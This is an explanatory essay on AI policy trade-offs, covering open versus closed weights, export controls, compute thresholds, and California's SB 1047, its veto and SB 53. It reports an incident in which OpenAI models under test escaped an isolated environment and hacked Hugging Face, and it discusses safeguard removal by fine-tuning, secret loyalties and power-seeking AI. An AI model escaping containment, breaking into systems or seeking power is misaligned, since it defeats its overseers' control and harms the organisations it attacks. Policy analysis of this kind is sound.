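# AI policy disputes in which misuse, misalignment and concentration of power pulled in different directions

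## How can a policy against one AI danger make another worse?

General-purpose AI models learn from large amounts of text, images and other data, and can write, program, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, partly because of the cost. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Governments have several reasons to regulate these models. People may use them to do harm, the models may escape human control, or their owners may grow too powerful for anyone else to check. A rule that reduces one of these dangers can increase another, which causes much of the disagreement over AI policy.

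Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes the choice as one between control and distribution. Control means things like reserving frontier models for governments and trusted parties, or restricting what researchers publish. Distribution means wide access, plus openness about what governments and AI companies do with their own systems. Fear of a catastrophic attack argues for control, fear of a small ruling group argues for distribution, and Barak expects neither extreme to end well. (Barak works at OpenAI, though the essay gives only his own opinions. OpenAI sells access to its models to the general public, and the essay favours keeping the best models widely available.)

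### Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm, such as cyberattacks, biological attacks or the repression of a population. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly catches people trying to do this. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and fraud.

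Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, at worst beyond human control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. No human had directed this. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a main cause was the models' search for answers to test problems, some of which no model had ever solved. It called the incident a "warning shot", though it had commercial reasons to play it down.

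Concentration of power means a few companies, or one government, gaining control of advanced AI that others cannot check. Ownership of computing power is a rough measure of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five firms compete with one another, and owning chips is far from ruling people, but the worry is what the chips could make possible later. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings have always needed many willing people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), and that a group with enough AI workers would no longer have to persuade people to take part.

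### Open models, closed models and why release is final

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. The weights of a closed model stay on company servers, and outsiders can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them. People often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates their openness, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven degrees of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use.

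The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns, suspend accounts and fix the model for every user at once. Anthropic relied on this kind of monitoring to disrupt the hackers and fraudsters. A developer can't enforce any of these measures on someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes very little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. Licence terms are a poor substitute for these controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly used its models anyway.

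Once a model's weights are released, nobody can take them back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but copies on private drives survive and their owners can post them again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, helped write the framework and has no incentive to exaggerate this point. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and some twenty other organisations conceded the same point in Nvidia's letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and many of the other signatories publish open models or build products on them.

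The two camps agree on the fact but disagree about what follows from it. A developer in doubt might therefore wait to keep both options open, but waiting is safe only if its consequences are reversible too. 80,000 Hours argues that an extreme concentration of power would also be very hard to undo. People whose labour nobody needs, for example, could not put pressure on those in power by striking.

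Many people on both sides try to narrow the question to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. If a comparable model is already on the internet, one more may change little. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many successive releases can each add an acceptably small risk while the total becomes large.

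### How the aims collide

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends restricting access to dangerous capabilities to defend against misuse. It also recommends measures against misalignment, including monitoring and access control, in case training fails to give the model the right aims. These are sensible engineering ideas, and Google DeepMind is well placed to carry them out because it develops closed models, but they require somebody to decide who gets access.

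Withholding a model's weights keeps its safeguards in place, but it also preserves the developer's power over everyone who depends on the model. The developer sets the price, chooses the permitted uses and can cut a customer off. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons but still objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. (Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which hosts open models for its customers.) Withholding weights can also hinder work on misalignment. Some research into how models reason requires direct access to the parameters, as Tse and colleagues note, and a paid interface does not provide it.

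It is less clear whether publishing weights makes misalignment itself worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in July 2026 that open models may be riskier in this respect too, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. It proposed testing to find out, and opposed a ban.

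Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the United States uses export controls to keep the best ones from China. These controls require a government licence to send a good, software or technology abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls denying them chips the most efficient way to stop an authoritarian government from building the strongest models and using them for conquest or repression. Such a policy targets both misuse and one government's concentration of power.

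Export controls may encourage racing, in which rivals cut safety work to reach a capability first. A government that loses access to foreign chips has a reason to build its own, to treat AI as a contest and to hide its progress. The country in front has a reason to hurry while its lead lasts. Barak, who thinks export controls can give the United States some time, tells a hypothetical story in which Washington confines frontier models to laboratories and national security, China gives up open models for a secret programme, and each side is driven by fear of the other. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours points out that a developer with no competitors would feel no pressure to skimp on safety. The effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead. A large and secure lead might calm a race, while a lead of a few months, which either side could hope to change, might well intensify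 it.

Many AI developers own few chips and rent them over the internet from cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power this way, according to Epoch AI. A know-your-customer rule, like those for banks, would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report some customers. This could expose a hostile government or criminal group that was training a dangerous model on rented chips. But it would also tell the largest cloud companies, several of which develop competing models, more about who is building what, and it would give officials a list of customers. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Barak makes a similar point about very intrusive inspection of AI development. How bad the tradeoff is depends on details such as who may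 read the records and for what purpose.

Technical work that makes AI less likely to be misaligned can also make it easier to misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider hypothetical AI agents that surpass humans at virtually every intellectual task. If such agents have aims that nobody intended, they will probably seek power, because power helps with almost any aim. If researchers instead succeed in making the agents reliably try to do what their operators want, the agents will do so for a would-be dictator too. An unreliable AI is of limited use for a coup, because the plotters cannot count on it to follow the plan.

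Critics of the first half of this argument say that moderate power is enough for most purposes, and that an AI might do better by pursuing its task directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI whose goal has no natural stopping point, such as maximising some quantity, would still benefit from taking more power. They think the dilemma is escapable, and that the size of the trade-off depends on the alignment technique and the surrounding society. They put their hopes in robust models, methods for containing a system whatever its aims, and above all good governance.

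### Where the aims agree

Protecting closed weights from thieves helps against all three dangers. A thief could strip the safeguards from the most capable models, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company. The same security helps to contain a misaligned model, and OpenAI tightened control over access to its weights after the July break-in. Strong internal security also makes it harder for an executive or a spy inside the company to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, which is partly why 80,000 Hours recommends it.

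The obstacles to securing model weights are mostly practical. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and securing the hardware supply chain would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold, and would have to work more closely with security agencies to get it. The expense would burden small developers most, so even this policy would tend to concentrate power to some degree. That effect is much weaker than with chips or withheld weights, and I know of no party that argues for leaving the weights easy to steal.

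### Counting compute

A rule also has to specify which models it covers, preferably before their training is finished. Several laws use training compute instead of the more natural test, dangerous capability, because developers can estimate compute in advance but cannot reliably predict capability. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies.

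For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

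6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train the model, but well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

The aims conflict again over where to set the compute threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also puts legal costs on smaller developers, who can least afford them. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation when the model is used. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, weakens the link further because it produces a capable model with much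 less compute than training from scratch.

Disputes over rules like these can be settled, in the narrow sense that the rule's fate is clear, without anyone winning the argument. Legislators may enact the rule, or a governor may veto it, leaving its supporters free to return with a narrower bill. An agency may withdraw an issued rule or leave a proposal unfinished for years, so that companies never learn whether they will have to comply. Events can also make a rule ineffective, for example when a developer in another country publishes a model as capable as the ones the rule was meant to keep closed.

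## What did California's SB 1047 demand, and why did open-source developers fight it?

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the fight was over modified copies of a model, because the rules for those copies determined whether a company could safely publish the model's weights.

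### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would qualify. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold could change only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the bill would therefore have stopped covering a model trained with 10²⁶ operations once that training cost less than $100 million.

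Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who did fine-tuning on that scale became a "developer", with all of a developer's duties.

These figures undercut the common complaint that the bill would soon catch many startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, gave Wiener this warning and pointed to at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But that figure applied to the compute spent on fine-tuning a covered model, and the firm was counting the total training compute of models that were not fine-tunes of covered models. The firm also noted that several startups had raised well over $100 million, but that was their funding, not their spending on a single training run. A few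 of them might eventually have spent that much on one model.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a human;
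- other harms of comparable gravity.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses dealt mainly with misuse. The clause on limited oversight covered misalignment, because it applied even if no human intended the damage. This was deliberate, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave loss of control over autonomous AI systems as a reason for the bill.

The definition also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or "materially enabled". This put a version of marginal risk into the bill. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

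### The duties

The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, before training it. Before training, a developer also had to be capable of a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. A shutdown can end some kinds of misuse, but it matters most for a model that has started to act on its own.

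The bill required the developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for changes other people might later make to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer could choose the tests, but the protocol had to be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full one.

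Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same rules applied before the developer used the model internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. This helps guard against misalignment, because a model can do damage from inside the company that built it.

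Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that worked carefully but turned out to be wrong could therefore still have had a good defence.

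SB 1047 required developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a model acting autonomously in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The bill protected employees from retaliation if they reported dangerous models to the state, even if the company had broken no law. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

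The attorney general would enforce all this in civil court. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means $10 million and then $30 million. Such penalties were available only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The court could also award damages, for which the bill set no ceiling. As the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explained, a judge could also order a developer to fix a dangerous model before any harm occurred. (The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation.)

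The bill imposed binding duties on companies to prevent misuse and misalignment, but it did less about concentration of power. It would have given outsiders some view into the big developers by making them publish their protocols and by protecting whistleblowers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve the state's regulations. The most ambitious measure against concentration was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, preferably at the University of California. But the bill only set up a group to plan the cluster, and only if the legislature later funded that work.

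According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's website, an earlier version would also have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and avoid price discrimination, so that small developers had the same opportunities as large ones. Wiener dropped this requirement in August after startups and larger companies objected.

### The case from modified copies

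The opponents' main argument starts from the fact that a developer no longer controls a model once other people have downloaded its weights. The AI Alliance, whose members include universities but also Meta, IBM and other companies that publish open models, made this point in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Nobody in the dispute seriously denied it.

Opponents argued that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for what strangers did with their models. Meta wrote that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers" because they could be liable for someone else's use of their technology, Government Technology reported. Mozilla (2024), writing jointly with EleutherAI, which publishes open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, asked legislators to match each party's responsibility to its ability to cause or prevent harm. It gave the example of a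 word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

If a developer cannot control a risk but has to pay for it, the safest course is not to release the model. The AI Alliance said that liability for all kinds of downstream uses would make open release "unviable". Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI and writes widely used open-source software, made the same argument about general-purpose tools. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) predicted that in practice only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would still be able to make such tools. A closed developer faces the same kind of liability, but it can watch its users, cut off the dangerous ones and charge the rest enough to cover the risk.

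The last step leads to concentration of power. Many startups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. If Meta stopped publishing its models, these startups would have to rent from a few closed developers. In a Fortune opinion article, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned that students and academic researchers, who already have far less data and computing power than the big companies, would lose the models they study. Li had a stake too, since Andreessen Horowitz had funded her new startup and the Stanford institute she co-directed received money from Google and IBM.

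Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and other prominent researchers also opposed the bill. Andrew Ng, who invests in AI startups, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Ng and Howard both wanted the law to regulate applications instead of models. Under their approach, a hospital that used AI to diagnose patients would have duties, but the developer of the underlying model would not. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June, Howard (2024) traced part of the problem to the bill's definition of artificial intelligence. A legislative committee had originally meant the definition for whole systems, but the bill applied it to models.

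Regulating applications works well for hospitals and banks, because regulators can find them and they want to stay in business. It does much less to stop someone who wants to attack a power grid and won't obey the rules. Andreessen Horowitz replied, correctly, that cyberattacks and biological weapons were already crimes. But criminal law prevents an attack only if the threat of punishment deters the attacker or the police arrive in time. The bill targeted developers, who might be able to prevent an attack much earlier.

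The argument about modified copies has merit, but its strength depends on how much liability the bill created. Hardly any company would publish a powerful model if it had to pay whenever anyone misused a copy. But if developers had to pay only for careless releases, a careful company could keep publishing models, though it would have to do some testing and accept some legal uncertainty.

### How the sponsors replied

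Wiener maintained that the liability was narrow. In a letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, Wiener (2024) pointed out that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, can already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 would only let the attorney general sue, and only the developers of very expensive models. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made the same point.

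Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was weaker than Wiener suggested, because contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is a fair point about customers whose software fails, but it is less convincing about victims of an attack on critical infrastructure, most of whom would have no contract with the developer.

Wiener also wrote on 1 July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. This understated the bill's reach. The version at the time still allowed penalties without any harm, and even the final text allowed court orders before harm occurred.

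The sponsors had a stronger reply on shutdowns. Li and others warned that the bill required a "kill switch" in every large model, which would leave people afraid that the software they built on might disappear. Wiener said the shutdown duty was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this clear. Andreessen Horowitz thought the July wording exempted such copies of modified versions but not of the original model. The final text exempted both, so Meta would have had to be able to turn off its own copies of a covered model, but not copies on other people's computers.

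Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which sponsored the bill, defended the liability it imposed. He told Government Technology that a company imposing a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences. Wiener presented the bill as friendly to openness. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that he thought it would encourage developers to deal with risks early without unduly burdening people who built on their models.

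Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, was willing to accept that some models should stay closed. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, described a lifelong support for open source but did not regard it as good in all circumstances. People were already using an open model to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, in breach of its licence, and nobody could recall it. Bengio wanted a democratic process to set the acceptable level of risk, instead of leaving it to whichever company was most reckless. (Wiener's office helped to place the article.)

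Bengio also signed a letter with fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They told TIME and California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, noting that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. Lessig's support was notable because he was himself an advocate of openness who had founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work.

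### What the August amendments changed

In mid-August Wiener rewrote much of the bill to address its critics' objections. The description of the changes below relies mainly on Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and the bill's final text.

| Provision | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
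| Signed statements to the state | Perjury if knowingly false | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without any harm | Mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, under an expanded board |
| Fine-tuning that creates duties | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, and more than $10 million |
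| Link between model and harm | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Neither named |

These changes resolved some objections. Developers no longer had to fear a perjury charge, and a small startup that fine-tuned a model clearly had no developer's duties. The bill also replaced "reasonable assurance", which Mozilla and its co-signatories had complained was open-ended, with "reasonable care", a standard familiar to courts.

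The objection about modified copies still applied to the final bill, in a weaker form. The bill required developers to consider what others might do to a model, including removing its safeguards, and banned release if a modified copy would pose an unreasonable risk. Since fine-tuning can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model, refusals and filters would have done little to justify releasing one. The developer would have had to show that the underlying model lacked dangerous abilities or added little to what attackers could already do. A closed developer with the same model could have relied on monitoring instead. The bill would therefore have allowed open release, but with a lower limit on dangerous abilities than for closed models.

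Critics could still complain that nobody knew how to meet the standard. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, had objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The final text let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of companies that built similarly powerful models. Most of those companies kept their best models closed, so an open developer might have had to defend itself against a comparison with firms that could monitor every user.

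SB 1047 voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto users in return for access to the model. This made sense for large companies dealing with ordinary customers, who rarely negotiate their terms. But it also meant that a company giving its model away could not use its licence to pass the legal risk to recipients.

The bill had always excluded harm from publicly accessible information, but a clarification in August increased the developers' exposure by limiting this exclusion to information an ordinary person could access. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The harm would count even if an expert could have done this without the model.

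After the amendments, the AI Alliance said it was still concerned, above all that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. Some California Democrats in Congress also acknowledged the improvements, but the House Science Committee Democrats' letter (2024) still described "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

### Who would have been liable for an attack?

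Suppose a large company trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $200 million, then publishes the weights. A startup fine-tunes the model to write software, using 5 × 10²³ operations at a cost of $500,000, and publishes the result. An attacker downloads the startup's version, uses it to get precise instructions for attacking an electricity grid, and causes $600 million of damage.

The attacker has committed a crime under existing law, but may be abroad, unknown or penniless. The startup is not a developer under SB 1047, because it used only one-sixtieth of the compute and spent only one-twentieth of the money that the bill's definition requires. The victims could still sue the startup for ordinary negligence, as they could without the bill.

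For the large company, the attack could count as a critical harm because the damage exceeds $500 million and the attacker used precise instructions from the model. But the company would probably not be liable under the bill if the attacker could easily have found the same instructions online or would have succeeded without the model. Even if the model made the difference, the attorney general would have to show that the company had broken one of its duties. The company would have a good defence if it had tested for this kind of fine-tuning, found no dangerous ability and documented the work well, but not if it had skipped the tests or had seen the danger and published anyway.

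For a first violation, the careless company could face a penalty of up to $20 million, which is 10% of $200 million. The damages could be far larger, since the attack cost $600 million. Open developers worried about this liability, and defending themselves by showing reasonable care could still have meant an expensive trial.

A drafting problem makes the answer less certain. The bill's definition of a modified copy, or "covered model derivative", included a fine-tune below the compute threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the startup's cheap version was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a mistake, since the supporters' summary described derivatives as copies or modified versions in general. The gap might not have protected the company anyway, because the original model could still have "materially enabled"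 the attack, and the company had to address possible dangerous fine-tuning in its own protocol.

If the startup instead spent $40 million and used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have created a new covered model. It would have to test the model, write a protocol, hire an auditor and take reasonable care before publishing. It would also be the obvious target for the attorney general. The large company would be at less risk but could still face liability, because its own protocol had to consider whether someone might use its model to create another dangerous one.

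### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two best-known developers of closed models both expected to be subject to the amended bill, but they disagreed about it when they wrote about it on 21 August. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, mainly because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. It argued that weapons of mass destruction were a national security matter, that federal agencies had expertise California would have to compete for, and that a patchwork of state laws might drive companies and engineers elsewhere. It also thought that federal authorities should decide the balance between open and closed models, since this affected export controls and foreign investment.

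Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was nearly true, since OpenAI objected to California enforcing the rules but did not argue that any particular test or safeguard was unworkable. Bengio also preferred federal rules but doubted that a gridlocked Congress would pass them.

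Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had asked for amendments in July and thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. As Anthropic wanted, Wiener had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and greatly reduced the state's power to enforce it before any harm occurred. He had not removed the identity checks for cloud customers, lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents or narrowed the whistleblower protections. Anthropic also worried that the state might use audits and court orders to dictate safety methods that the science did not yet support.

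Anthropic listed as one benefit that developers would share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, with the quality of their safety protocols affecting their liability. This was very close to what Meta and the AI Alliance feared most. Anthropic could monitor its users and withdraw its models, so the rule would have burdened it much less, and it did not discuss open-weight models in its letter.

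## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, and what did later state laws keep?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Senate had passed it 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, but overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to prevent them.

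### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Still, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

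Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open-source or open-weight models, although earlier that month he had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers. That worry was almost the opposite of the message's complaint that the bill covered too little, since extending the bill to more small developers would not ease their fears about it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and had supported the bill, pointed out the contradiction in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* and concluded that the stated reason was not the real one. He argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who blamed aggressive lobbying. The lobbying had certainly been extensive, and business groups were pleased with the veto. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had opposed the bill and called its restrictions "unworkable".

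None of this proves that lobbyists changed Newsom's mind. His critics inferred a motive from his weak explanation, and a governor who sincerely believed the industry's warnings might have vetoed the bill too. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, believed at least Newsom's statement that he wanted to regulate AI further, and turned out to be right.

### Would covering smaller models have helped?

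Newsom's objection to regulating models by size had some merit, because SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have exempted a cheap model specialised in designing viruses, however dangerous it was.

But covering small models would have made the open-source objection much stronger. Startups, universities and hobbyists publish many of these models, which SB 1047 did not cover. If testing and an audit cost $500,000, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million model but 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. A law could instead cover only models with dangerous capabilities, whatever their size, but then small developers would have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to them.

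Newsom's remarks about high-risk settings suggest the approach Ng and Howard had favoured, regulating uses of AI instead of models. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, according to the California Governor's Office (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024), many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes and decisions by health insurers. Regulating uses would have eased the open-source objection, but it would have done little to stop terrorists, or a misaligned model that does damage before its developer releases it.

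Use-based rules might not have spared open developers for long either. Mowshowitz expected legislators to target these developers once people were openly using their models to break the rules. Ball feared the paperwork such rules would require. California already made would-be government contractors document all their uses of generative AI, and he did not want the same for the rest of the economy.

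SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes his stated reason for the veto harder to believe. It still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out small, specialised models just as SB 1047 did. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, but that would mean he objected mainly to the duties.

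### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice. Because Li had opposed SB 1047, Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had won.

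The working group was friendlier to regulation than that. Its final report, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released in June, strongly emphasised transparency and reporting. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to include these ideas, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the groups behind SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. His office published a joint statement from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar with the announcement.

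SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table compares its enacted text, taken from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), with the final version of SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; penalties of up to 10% of the training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | No duty of care; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban on release |
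| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop training and all copies it controlled | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Published frameworks | Redacted safety protocol | Safety framework from large developers, which they must follow |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees generally | New protections for employees who work on safety risks |
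| CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster, if funded | Much the same |
| Open weights | No exemption; developer had to consider modified copies | No exemption; same disclosure duties as for closed models |

SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a safety framework, but they still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents.

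### What California traded away

Removing the duty of care and the ban on dangerous releases mainly helped open developers, who no longer had to worry about liability for modified copies. Under SB 53, a company can publish the weights of a dangerous model if it describes the risks honestly and follows its own framework. This preserves wide access to models and reduces the legal pressure towards concentration, but it weakens protection against misuse.

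The hypothetical attack on an electricity grid, which caused $600 million of damage, would no longer be large enough to count under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A larger attack might not count either, because the law's clause on cyberattacks covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, not a person who gets instructions from it.

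If the company had lied about its safety tests, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a $20 million penalty in the same example, plus damages. The victims could still sue for negligence.

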